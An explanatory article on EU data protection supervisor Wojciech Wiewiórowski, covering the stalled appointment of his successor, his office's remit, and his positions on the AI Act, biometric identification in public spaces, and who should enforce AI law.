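# Wojciech Wiewiórowski on the EU AI Act, biometric identification and data protection oversight

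## Who Wiewiórowski is and what his office does

Wojciech Wiewiórowski is a Polish legal scholar who has been the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) since December 2019. The title refers to both him and the independent authority he heads, which oversees how the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies handle personal data and advises on EU legislation. His time in the post spans almost the whole life of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, from the first policy paper to the first round of amendments. In those years he took a public stand on whether anyone should be allowed to identify people by their faces in public spaces, who should enforce AI law, and how to oversee the AI that EU institutions use themselves.

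### Career and appointment

According to the EDPS's biography, *Wojciech Wiewiórowski*, Wiewiórowski advised Poland's interior minister on e-government and ran the ministry's informatisation department before moving into data protection. From 2010 to 2014 he headed Poland's data protection authority as Inspector General for the Protection of Personal Data. In December 2014 he became Assistant Supervisor at the EDPS under Giovanni Buttarelli. Buttarelli died on 20 August 2019, and Wiewiórowski took over for the rest of the term. He is also an adjunct professor of law at the University of Gdańsk.

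The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then appointed him to the post in his own right through *Decision (EU) 2019/2071*, signed on 5 December 2019. His term ran from 6 December 2019 to 5 December 2024.

### Why he is still in office

Nobody has replaced him. The Commission draws up a list of candidates after a public call, and Parliament and the Council (the body of member state governments) must then agree on one name, so either can delay the appointment. Under Regulation 2018/1725, which governs the office, an outgoing Supervisor stays in office until a successor arrives. The Commission told Euronews that there is no legal deadline for the selection (*Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end*, 2025).

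The candidates' hearings were due before the term ended but slipped to January 2025 because the Commission was slow to approve its shortlist, Kroet reported in *Six months without a new EU privacy chief, and still no deal* (2025). Parliament's civil liberties committee then ranked the four candidates in a secret ballot. The European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog* lists 32 votes for Gencarelli, who had spent twelve years in managerial data protection jobs at the Commission; 30 for François Pellegrini, a former vice-president of the French data protection authority; 26 for Wiewiórowski, the sitting Supervisor; and 11 for Anna Pouliou, the data protection officer of the physics laboratory CERN. The German outlet Heise, in *Too critical?*, reported the result alongside Wiewiórowski's dispute with the Commission, whose use of Microsoft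 365 he had found illegal. Because the ballot was secret, there is no way to check whether the dispute lost him votes.

Member states' ambassadors instead backed Wiewiórowski for a second term, with Gencarelli as runner-up, as Bonini reported in *EU Council chooses Wiewiórowski over Gencarelli for European privacy guarantor role* (2025). Because Poland held the Council's rotating presidency and the Council's choice was a Pole, the next three presidencies, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland, were left to negotiate with Parliament. The size of his majority remains secret. In an August 2025 reply, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2025), Council officials refused to release the figures, arguing that publishing them would make a deal less likely. Both sides had voted again on 7 and 8 April 2025, with the same results, and Stieffatre described the talks as at a standstill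 in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*.

Much of the public argument has been about Gencarelli. In March 2025 a think tank and a group of privacy academics wrote to the heads of the EU institutions that he had a conflict of interest, and that appointing him would tilt the system of checks and balances towards the Commission. They wanted a "candidate whose independence is beyond doubt" (quoted in Kroet, 2025). No former Commission official has ever held the job. Computer Weekly reported a similar complaint, which argued that current Commission employees should be excluded because the post's core task is to oversee the Commission. Gencarelli has been on leave from the EU civil service during the selection, which may ease some of the worry about current ties but doesn't address past ones. The Commission did not answer a June 2025 letter on the subject, and the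 European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Kroet (2025), in *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission's silence on EU privacy chief*, noted that the inquiry concerned only the missing reply and not the alleged conflict.

Denmark hoped to settle the choice of the next EDPS head by the end of 2025 but failed. In January 2026 a senior EDPS official said the choice mattered for the "stability and authority" of the office, according to *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed* (Newman, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the EDPS website still listed Wiewiórowski as Supervisor, although his term had ended on 5 December 2024.

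Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former federal data protection commissioner, wrote in a social media post of 8 October 2026 that the Supervisor had been a mere caretaker for two years because Parliament and the Council could not agree, and that this is how one damages independent supervisory authorities (Kelber, 2026). He added that he was glad German law had capped his own time as caretaker at six months. Kelber did not explain how the damage happens, but one way is fairly obvious. The Supervisor oversees Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and all three have a role in choosing who holds the job. A fixed term normally limits that dependence for years at a time, whereas a caretaker could lose the post whenever Parliament and the Council reach a deal. However, Wiewiórowski's legal powers are unchanged, and his office has continued to audit, advise and publish. Any harm would be in cases he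 pursued less hard than he might have, which outsiders can hardly observe.

### Supervising, advising and watching technology

Three laws cover most of data protection in the EU, and which one applies determines whether a case comes to him. The GDPR, the general data protection law, applies to companies and most public bodies in the member states. The Law Enforcement Directive covers personal data that national police and criminal justice authorities handle. Regulation 2018/1725 (EUDPR) is the GDPR's counterpart for the EU institutions, which here include agencies such as the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and the national laws that implement the Directive, and the EDPS enforces the EUDPR.

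Wiewiórowski explained the split with an example in an interview with the think tank Confrontations Europe, *European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). Someone with a data protection problem at a shop or hotel in Brussels goes to the Belgian authority, while someone with the same problem at the European Parliament, or at an EU agency anywhere in Europe, goes to the EDPS. Isabelle Roccia of the privacy professionals' association IAPP told Kroet that the office supervises close to 80 EU bodies. Wiewiórowski told Confrontations Europe that the hardest and most contentious part is supervising Europol, Frontex and the EU's judicial and prosecution bodies, where data protection questions also involve national security and foreign affairs.

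Many people evidently do not know which bodies the EDPS oversees. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and most were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The rise came from complaints about private companies, national authorities and international organisations, over which Wiewiórowski has no power. He cannot, for example, fine a technology company for breaking the GDPR. He linked the rise to "the growing use of automated and AI-based tools".

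Outside the EU institutions he supervises, Wiewiórowski can only advise. When the Commission, Parliament and the Council prepare laws that touch on personal data, the EDPS gives its opinion, sometimes jointly with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The board brings together the national authorities and the EDPS, and his office provides its secretariat. He counted 145 legislative consultations in 2025. In one opinion from that year, on a common system for returning people who are in the EU illegally, the office recommended an in-depth assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Lawmakers are free to ignore such advice, which includes nearly everything Wiewiórowski has asked for on the AI Act, whether in opinions, speeches or interviews.

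The office also monitors technology so that it can give advice before products arrive. Its main publication in this area is TechSonar, an annual report on technologies that its staff expect to matter within a few years. The EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) describes how they choose them. Staff from the technology, policy, supervision and AI units propose candidates, and a taskforce of technical, legal and policy experts cuts the list to six. They assess each of the six on expected market growth and on a privacy risk ratio, which combines a qualitative judgement with a number based on EDPB guidelines for assessing risky data processing. Each trend then has one author and two rounds of review, all within the office.

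The growth figures deserve some suspicion because they come from public market forecasts. The agentic AI market, for example, is forecast to grow from 3.6 billion dollars in 2024 to nearly 171 billion in 2034. But the choice of topics has held up well. Five of the six topics in this edition are about AI: agentic AI, AI companions, automated proctoring of online exams, personalised learning and coding assistants. The sixth is confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it.

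The chapter on agentic AI, by the EDPS staff member Andy Goldstein, is a good example of the method. He uses "agentic AI" to mean systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, often by coordinating several AI agents. In his medical example, one agent reads scans, another pulls the patient's history from health records, a third combines the two, requests more tests and suggests diagnoses, and a fourth runs the whole process. In November 2025 Goldstein described such systems as an early-stage research topic. That description is out of date because AI models now commonly work in teams of agents, but the risk he describes has become more pressing.

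Under data protection law, an organisation should know in advance which personal data it will collect and why. An agentic system works out its own intermediate steps, so nobody can fully list beforehand what it will look up, and Goldstein warns that it might choose new uses for the data as it works. It also keeps a memory that outlasts the task, and it may pass data between agents and to outside services. If the patient in the example later asked for a copy of her data, or wanted it erased, someone would have to find every place that holds a piece of her record or a conclusion drawn from it. Goldstein thinks such rights would be very difficult to honour. He adds that if the system causes harm, the developer, the organisation that deployed it and the user who gave the instructions could each blame the others.

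Those are a staff member's findings. Wiewiórowski wrote the foreword, where he predicts that people will do fewer tasks themselves and become "shepherds of AI agents". He worries that giving machines more autonomy could leave people with less control over their own decisions and less responsibility for them.

### Necessity and proportionality

Most of his arguments about AI rest on a legal test that is much older than the technology. Anyone who wants to process personal data in a way that intrudes on people's rights should first show that the processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive means would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion on everyone it affects. He applied the test to biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour, such as faces, fingerprints, voice or gait) in *The State of Biometrics*, a speech he gave on 7 October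 2020. EU law prohibits processing such data in principle and allows it only under a limited number of conditions.

His main point was that people discussing face recognition, who tend to begin with its accuracy, should first ask whether it is needed: "We should not use a perfect system that we do not need". His office had applied this principle to the EU institutions it supervises. It accepted biometric systems for security in a few cases but rejected them for recording staff working hours, because an attendance sheet or a magnetic badge is enough.

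The supermarket case is harder. One of Spain's biggest chains had installed face recognition in 40 shops to catch the few people whom courts had banned from them. To find them, the system had to process every customer's face, and it would have to do so even if it never mistook an innocent shopper for a banned one. Wiewiórowski gave no verdict because the Spanish data protection authority had opened an investigation that July, but he left little doubt about which question he thought the chain should have asked first.

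Two people can apply the same test in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. A shop manager could argue that only cameras work, because guards with photographs miss most of the people they are looking for. Whether that makes the cameras necessary depends on how much security the shop is entitled to. Whether they are proportionate depends on how much weight one gives to a brief scan that most customers never notice. Wiewiórowski gives it a lot of weight because he thinks the fear of surveillance alone is enough to change how people behave.

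### The AI Act's timeline

The Commission set out its first ideas for regulating AI in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Wiewiórowski told Confrontations Europe that he had at first been somewhat sceptical, because the GDPR's principles already applied to AI, though he saw open questions about matters such as liability. The EDPB and the EDPS responded to the proposal in June 2021 with their Joint Opinion 5/2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. It also gave the EDPS new powers over AI in the EU institutions. The requirements for high-risk AI systems, which the Act permits but regulates because they can harm health, safety or fundamental rights, were due to start applying in August 2026. On 19 November 2025, however, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act through the Digital Omnibus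 on AI, and on 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on it. The deal moves the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as Schröter reported in *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2026). Wiewiórowski told a press conference on the day of the deal that he could not be happy about the postponement, but he accepted that some of the changes were needed. The deal also explicitly bans using AI to make sexual content without the consent of the person shown.

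## Whether to ban biometric identification in public spaces

Wiewiórowski wanted the AI Act to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, but the Act bans it only in part. Remote biometric identification means working out who someone is from a distance by comparing their face, gait, voice or other traits with a database of many people. He distinguishes it from biometric verification, which checks that one person is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. In April 2021 he told a conference of privacy professionals that a ban on identification made more sense than a ban on every use of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Nuance and focus the watchwords on facial recognition for more privacy officials*.

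### From a question to a ban

His first public statement on the subject was a blog post from October 2019, when he was still serving out Buttarelli's term. In *Facial recognition*, Wiewiórowski (2019) asked whether there was any evidence yet "that we need the technology at all", and ruled out efficiency and convenience as sufficient reasons. He also saw a problem with consent, which the GDPR accepts as a basis for using biometric data only if it is explicit and freely given, because nobody can refuse a camera that covers a square they have to cross. He did not yet ask for a ban, but he wanted the EU to decide whether a democratic society could ever permit face recognition, and to discuss safeguards only if the answer was yes.

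In Opinion 4/2020 on the Commission's White Paper, issued in June 2020, his office supported a moratorium on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public spaces (EDPS, 2020). The moratorium was to last until the public had debated the matter and the EU had a legal framework that guaranteed proportionality for each specific use. The office's main concern was "function creep", where a system installed for one purpose ends up serving others. During the pandemic, for example, some people wanted to use recognition cameras to check masks, distances and body temperatures. The opinion still accepted that public authorities could use remote identification in a national emergency, under strict conditions and for a limited time. In his October 2020 speech Wiewiórowski backed the moratorium in his own name, saying that nobody yet fully understood what the technology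 does to individuals and societies.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Wiewiórowski called for a ban two days later. According to Reuters' *Facial recognition should be banned, EU privacy watchdog says*, the proposal would have let the police use face recognition to look for missing children or criminals and in cases of terrorist attacks. His statement, quoted by GDN Online, said that "a stricter approach is necessary". It covered private companies as well as the police, according to Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough*.

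He did not explain why a pause was no longer enough. One likely reason is that the moratorium he backed in 2020 was to end once the EU had a legal framework, and the Commission had just proposed one. The AI Act itself could therefore have lifted the moratorium.

In June 2021 the EDPB joined Wiewiórowski in calling for a ban. In the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), he and the board's chair, Andrea Jelinek, said jointly that remote biometric identification in public spaces "means the end of anonymity in those places". The board went further in 2022. According to Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning* (2022), the board, not Wiewiórowski, wrote that the practice has no place in a democratic society because it entails mass surveillance.

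He repeated his call in vaguer terms in October 2023, as the negotiations on the Act entered their last stage. In the EDPS press release, he asked for a ban on "AI systems posing unacceptable risks to individuals". Elsewhere in the release, his office specified that this included automated recognition of human features in public spaces.

### The argument for a ban

The fullest version of the argument is in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (EDPB and EDPS, 2021), so it belongs to the national authorities as much as to Wiewiórowski. It starts from the number of people affected, since a system has to process the faces of everyone who passes through an airport or a train station to identify a few of them. Most do not notice, because the scan requires nothing of them. The two bodies thought that nobody had solved the problem of how to inform these people properly or let them exercise their rights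 in time.

The opinion also argues that if people lose their reasonable expectation of being anonymous in a crowd, they will be less willing to speak, assemble, join groups or even move around. This is probably the most important step in the argument and the one with the least evidence. Opinion 4/2020 cites a finding by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that over 80% of Europeans oppose sharing their facial data with authorities, but people who oppose a practice may not stay home because of it. In his 2020 speech Wiewiórowski even said that the chilling effect would be the same whether or not the cameras were everywhere. That seems doubtful, because someone planning to join a protest would surely care how likely it is that a camera will be there.

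The Commission had proposed to restrict only "real-time" identification, which it distinguished from identification after a significant delay. The EDPB and the EDPS asked how long a delay counts as significant, since a mass system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They also doubted that a delay helps. If the police film a demonstration on Saturday and run the footage through a face database on Monday, they get the same list of names as they would from live identification, and people deciding whether to attend have just as much to fear.

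They likewise thought that the purpose of identification does not change how intrusive it is, so a private security firm that identifies passers-by intrudes on them as much as the police do. They did not believe that exceptions for serious crime would stay rare, because the number of suspects at large will almost always be "high enough" to justify running the system continuously. They concluded that the EU should ban automated recognition of human features in public spaces "in any context".

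### Why accuracy is a separate question

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on a police watchlist, and that the system wrongly matches 0.1% of the people who are not on it. Those 99,990 people then set off about 100 false alerts (99,990 × 0.001). Even if the system spots all 10 people on the watchlist, officers receive about 110 alerts, and ten out of every eleven point to the wrong person.

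Better software can reduce the number of false alerts. With a false match rate of 0.001% there would be about one, and a perfect system would produce none. Wiewiórowski asks about necessity first because even a perfect system would scan 99,990 people whom nobody is looking for.

He at first put more weight on the technology's errors than he did later. In the 2019 blog post he wrote that face recognition had never been fully accurate, that this had serious consequences for people it wrongly identified as criminals, and that there would never be enough data to eliminate bias. He also wrote that the pursuit of accuracy leads to endless collection of sensitive data. By April 2021 he told the privacy conference that accuracy and bias were a problem but not his office's top priority. He argued that everyone who works with AI wants it to be accurate, so officials who tried to improve the code would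 duplicate work, and he said, "We are not going to achieve this".

The two positions are compatible, but the later one has held up better, because a case for a ban that rests on errors gets weaker as the software improves. Good test results cannot refute the later argument, but for the same reason it persuades only people who already think that scanning a stranger's face for a moment does that person some harm.

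### The case for allowing exceptions

Opponents of a full ban mostly accept that constant surveillance would be wrong, but they argue that a narrow use can do a great deal of good with little harm to everyone else. If a child has been abducted and the police think the kidnapper is heading for a particular station, a ban "in any context" would forbid them to search for the child's face there, even for a single afternoon. The joint opinion doesn't address this case directly. It argues instead that there will almost always be enough other suspects to justify leaving the system on. The EDPS's own Opinion 4/2020 also raises the concern of function creep. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the law can keep a useful exception small.

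Some data protection officials support limited police use of face recognition. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* quotes Pasquale Stanzione, who chairs Italy's data protection authority, as saying that it "has significant investigative value" when the police use it sparingly and with proper safeguards, though it must not become a tool of mass surveillance. Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, defended his government's plans, saying "there is no generalised Big Brother", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. In Britain, which is outside the EU, the government promised new legislation after critics complained of an "alarming escalation" in police use, and conceded that "we have to use it proportionately", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

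The biometrics industry has tended to ask for rules instead of a ban. Biometric Update, a trade outlet, listed top executives of Microsoft, IBM and Amazon among those who favoured regulation in 2021. It described the policy debate as "wide-eyed and emotional" and said face recognition lacked public trust. In his 2020 speech, Wiewiórowski had also told an industry audience that biometrics would thrive only if the public trusted it. He thought that trust depended on honesty about each technology's limits and risks. He pointed out that millions of people choose to unlock their phones with their faces, while opposition to identifying people in public spaces was growing.

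### Evidence from Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran one of the larger recent trials of live face recognition over five months, ending on 31 October 2026. They made 100 deployments at 43 locations, using a system from the Japanese company NEC with cameras on or near marked police vehicles. The software compared each face with an alert list drawn from police databases. Police said the system pixelated the images of people not on the list and deleted them at once. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, gives totals of 1,380,882 scanned faces, 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders, and 10 people located for welfare checks.

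Nine of the 292 alerts were wrong. Police reported an error rate of 0.00065%, the share of scans that set off a false alert. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* contrasts this with 3.08%, the share of alerts that were false, and so the chance that an officer who responds to an alert approaches the wrong person. Both figures are correct. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said of the false alerts: "No one was arrested. No one made a complaint."

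These results weaken the argument that live face recognition makes too many mistakes. The false alert rate was about 150 times lower than in the watchlist example above, or fewer than one false alert per 100,000 people. Wiewiórowski's 2019 claim that errors will never disappear is still true, but nine errors in five months are a weak reason for a ban.

The trial is much less informative about necessity. All the figures come from the police, who spoke of a "tangible increase in community safety", as McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*. Testing that claim would require knowing how many of the 122 people the police would have caught anyway, or what the same officers would have achieved with ordinary patrols. The alerts also don't show how many people on the list walked past undetected.

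The trial does support the first step of the joint opinion. Only 283 scans, or about one in 4,900, produced a correct alert. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces, which led to 15 alerts and three arrests. Civil Liberties Australia objected that the police scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", which is close to what the EDPB and the EDPS had argued. The contacts with registered sex offenders also show how broad a watchlist can become. The AI Act does not allow live identification for checking on registered offenders in general, so part of what the Australian police count as success would be illegal in the EU.

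### What the AI Act bans

The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Council and Parliament, disagreed over the ban before they agreed the final text. In December 2022 the Council agreed a position, with Germany dissenting, that the campaign network EDRi criticised in *Remote biometric identification* for watering down the proposed ban. Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023 but gave it up in the December 2023 deal, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

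Article 5 of the Act allows the police to use live biometric identification in public spaces only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or to find suspects in a limited list of serious crimes, such as murder. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, when the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. A member state that wants to use these exceptions must pass a national law, which can be stricter than the Act.

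The table compares the joint opinion's requests with the Commission's proposal and the law as adopted in 2024.

| Use of AI | What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban in any context | Ban for police, with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and suspects | Same structure, with a shorter list of crimes and more safeguards |
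| Later identification from recordings | Ban | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk; police generally need authorisation and may not search without a target |
| Identification by private companies | Ban | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk, within the GDPR's limits on biometric data |
| Sorting people by biometric traits | Ban for ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation and other grounds of discrimination | Duty to inform people | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police datasets |
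| Emotion recognition | Ban, except for uses such as health and research | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and migration authorities | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
| Social scoring | Ban for everyone | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone, where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | Ban on police risk assessments of individuals | Allowed as high-risk | Ban where the assessment relies only on profiling or personality traits |

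Wiewiórowski and the national authorities got the least on identification, which mattered most to them. The lawmakers moved a good part of the way towards the joint opinion on each of the issues in the last four rows of the table, and nearly all the way on social scoring. They also banned building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The joint opinion had asked for a ban on large-scale identification online, and in 2020 Wiewiórowski had singled out Clearview AI for gathering three billion images in this way and selling its services to the police.

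The gap between the rules for live and later identification has grown since then. The June 2026 vote on simplifying the Act kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), so the ban on live identification still applies. But the authorisation rule for later identification is one of the high-risk requirements, which the May 2026 deal postponed to December 2027. Until then, the main limits on police searches of recorded footage are the Law Enforcement Directive and national law.

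### Italy tests the exceptions

Italy ran into this gap when it tried to use the exceptions. The government's draft decree largely repeated the Act's conditions for live identification. The problem was another article, on existing surveillance cameras, which would have let the police collect biometric data from everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares, stadiums and public events, and store it for seven days in case somebody committed a crime there, as Magenta (2026) explained in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*.

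The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were two separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after an offence. On that reading, the police would never identify anyone live, but for a week they would hold a searchable biometric record of people's presence in the square. The Italian draft shows how a ban on "real-time" identification without a clear definition could turn out to be meaningless in practice, as the joint opinion had warned in 2021.

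Italy's data protection authority found the decree's description of sensitive places too broad and wanted the text to state explicitly that analysis could take place only after a crime. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the decree risked "allowing the mass collection of biometric data in public spaces". A Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements, "so that is a clear prohibition".

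Ministers approved a revised decree on 4 August 2026. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026), it kept the basic scheme but ruled out a permanent biometric archive, gave the data protection authority a stronger role and added checks by both a prosecutor and a judge. For live identification, Il Sole 24 Ore mentions only the prosecutor. Senior police commanders apply to the prosecutor, who can authorise a search for up to 15 days and extend it for 15 more. The authorisation must specify the area and the people sought.

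If the police scan faces without authorisation, they must stop at once and delete all data except any "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The August text did not list those other bases. In July, the data protection authority had warned that such a vague exception would substantially weaken the safeguards, and had made its approval conditional on a tighter definition.

The rules entered into force on 30 September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). Two months is too short a time to tell whether the exception will stay small. The main sign will be how often prosecutors renew a 15-day authorisation or grant a new one for the same place, because back-to-back authorisations for one station would amount to the continuous scanning that the EDPB and the EDPS predicted.

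## Who should enforce AI law and how people can seek redress

Wiewiórowski wanted the national data protection authorities to enforce the whole AI Act, and he wanted anyone affected by an AI system to be able to complain. Lawmakers partly adopted both ideas. In 2020, however, his office was not yet sure what purpose a new AI law would serve.

### Early doubts

The Commission's White Paper said that existing law in many sectors did not specifically require transparency, traceability and human oversight of AI. In Opinion 4/2020, the EDPS replied that the GDPR already required all three wherever a system processes personal data. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people how their data is used and be able to show that they comply, and Article 22 limits fully automated decisions.

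The office also doubted that some of the problems were unique to AI. The Commission worried about autonomous behaviour and about products whose functions change after sale, but some automated trains run without AI, and ordinary software updates can also change what a product does. The office therefore asked for a proper analysis of which features of AI mattered, which gap in current law each one exposed, and how the new rules would close it.

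It acknowledged a gap in data protection law, which mainly protects individuals and so may do little for people harmed as a group. If predictive software keeps sending police patrols to the same neighbourhood, for example, the residents suffer as a group, but it is hard to name one person who has suffered discrimination.

The office also worried that the new rules would overlap with the GDPR. The Commission wanted high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. The GDPR already obliges organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing. A recruitment tool could pass the first check, but an employer that bought it could conclude from the second that using it would be unlawful. Two authorities might also give the employer opposite advice. The office asked the Commission to prevent such overlaps and to make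 the authorities cooperate.

Wiewiórowski at first doubted the purpose of the Act but came to accept it during the negotiations. In Key4biz's *Interview with W. Wiewiórowski (the European Data Protection Supervisor)*, from October 2024, he recalled, "I couldn't understand what the real role of this Act was." He now thought lawmakers had found a good approach, because they treated AI mainly as a matter of product and service safety and not of fundamental rights. He had already said in Communications Daily's *AI Will Drive GDPR Changes* (2023) that the negotiations had shown the need for regulation, though he still believed existing laws provided many of the tools. He did not say in either interview which gap in those laws had persuaded him.

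### The case for data protection authorities

After the Commission proposed the Act, the EDPB and EDPS asked in Joint Opinion 5/2021 for every member state to make its data protection authority the national AI supervisor. These authorities were already enforcing the GDPR against AI systems, so they had some understanding of the technology and experience in judging risks to people's rights. Most systems under the Act would also process personal data, so a separate AI supervisor's work would often overlap with the data protection authority's, and companies would have to deal with both.

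The two bodies had an obvious interest in this answer, since the EDPB consists of data protection authorities, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Their answer went well beyond Opinion 4/2020, which had asked only for cooperation and no overlap.

The EDPB and the EDPS also wanted supervisors to be completely independent, which the Commission's draft did not require. The draft obliged market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market or in use, to report to the Commission on some of their work. The Commission would also have chaired the new European AI Board and held a veto over its rules of procedure. The EDPB and the EDPS wanted the board to be free from political influence and able to act on its own initiative.

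Wiewiórowski gave Communications Daily the example of Russia's data protection authority, Roskomnadzor, to show why competence is not enough. He called it "a very good enforcer", but it also restricts access to information, which he considers incompatible with being an independent data protection authority.

The joint opinion's third request was that, as a general rule, an outside assessor should check high-risk systems before they reach the market. The Commission had proposed to let the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments. The EDPB and the EDPS conceded that the GDPR does not require outside assessment, but argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI.

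The two bodies had also found a "blind spot" in the proposal, which did not mention the people on whom organisations use AI. It set out duties for those who make and use the systems but gave no rights to, for example, someone a system wrongly marked as a fraud risk. They urged lawmakers to add rights and remedies for people subjected to AI systems.

Wiewiórowski's office returned to these points in Opinion 44/2023, issued in October 2023. According to the EDPS press release, it asked for a right to complain to an authority when a provider or user of an AI system breaks the Act, and for an explicit power for the EDPS to receive such complaints. It also wanted lawmakers to spell out the EDPS's tasks and powers as supervisor of AI in the EU institutions. The office again proposed data protection authorities as national supervisors, but this time said they should cooperate with authorities that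 have specific expertise in deploying AI. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Oversight Belongs With Privacy Authorities, Official Says* (2023) reports much the same reasons for this choice as in 2021, including experience with new technologies and independence.

Wiewiórowski's office supported having the AI Office, a newly proposed EU-level body, handle enforcement centrally in certain cases, especially cross-border ones. His office asked for a voting seat on the AI Office's management board and offered to run its secretariat, as it already did for the EDPB.

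### The case for other regulators

In 2024 Wiewiórowski praised the AI Act's product safety approach, which is also the main argument for having bodies other than data protection authorities enforce the Act. EU product law requires makers to show that their goods are safe, and authorities that know those goods check them once they are on sale. If the software in a surgical robot makes the arm slip, an authority that understands surgical robots is more useful to the patient than one that specialises in how long the hospital may keep her records.

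Data protection authorities had recognised part of this problem. The joint opinion noted that market surveillance can involve physical and laboratory checks on samples, and warned that such tasks could endanger the EDPS's existing work unless the law clarified them. Opinion 4/2020 had cited an EDPB survey in which most data protection authorities said they lacked enough staff, money and technical means. More money could fix some of these shortages, but a government that already has a well-equipped product regulator could reasonably question the need to build a second one.

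Another objection is that data protection authorities can themselves be fragmented. Germany has one in every state as well as a federal one. Heise reported that some German experts preferred the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, and later a separate federal digital authority. They argued that only this would ensure "uniform supervisory density".

Some people favour enforcement at EU level because a company that offers one chatbot in 27 countries could otherwise face 27 interpretations of the same rule. Wiewiórowski's office partly accepted this argument when it supported the AI Office. But the Commission was the body best placed to act for the whole EU, and he wanted supervisors to be independent of it.

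Wiewiórowski's argument about overlap is weaker than it first appears, because a bank using a credit-scoring system would have two regulators either way. If a financial regulator supervises the system under the AI Act, the bank must still answer to the data protection authority under the GDPR. If the data protection authority enforces the AI Act as well, the financial regulator must still enforce banking law. His case is stronger for uses such as policing, where the main danger is to people's rights and the government itself may be breaking the rules.

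### What the Act adopted

The lawmakers made roughly that distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, member states must choose a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. Financial regulators normally supervise high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services, and existing product regulators normally supervise AI in products such as medical devices. For most other uses, including recruitment and education, member states can choose the supervisor freely.

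The European Commission's *Article 70* requires the supervisors that member states choose to act "independently, impartially and without bias". This requirement improves on the 2021 proposal, but it deals more with how an authority should behave than with who can give it orders or dismiss its head. Market surveillance authorities still report to the Commission every year, including on any prohibited practices they have found.

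At EU level, a member state's representative, not the Commission, chairs the AI Board. But lawmakers placed the AI Office inside the Commission, so the AI Office has no management board on which Wiewiórowski could vote. His office is only an observer on the AI Board.

Wiewiórowski got little of what he wanted on outside assessment in the AI Act. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones can require a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess systems independently of their maker. Makers of tools that rank job applicants or grade exams assess their own products.

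Redress improved more. Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with reason to believe that somebody has broken it can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects them. A rejected job applicant could use both. But the market surveillance authority only has to take her complaint into account, whereas under the GDPR a data protection authority must investigate and tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if it ignores her. The AI Act also gives her no right to compensation.

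### Which authorities the member states chose

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, which examined their progress one week before the deadline, found most of them behind schedule. Where plans existed, they tended to divide market surveillance among several bodies. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), a law firm's overview, had already found some governments creating new authorities while others gave the work to existing ones, including data protection authorities.

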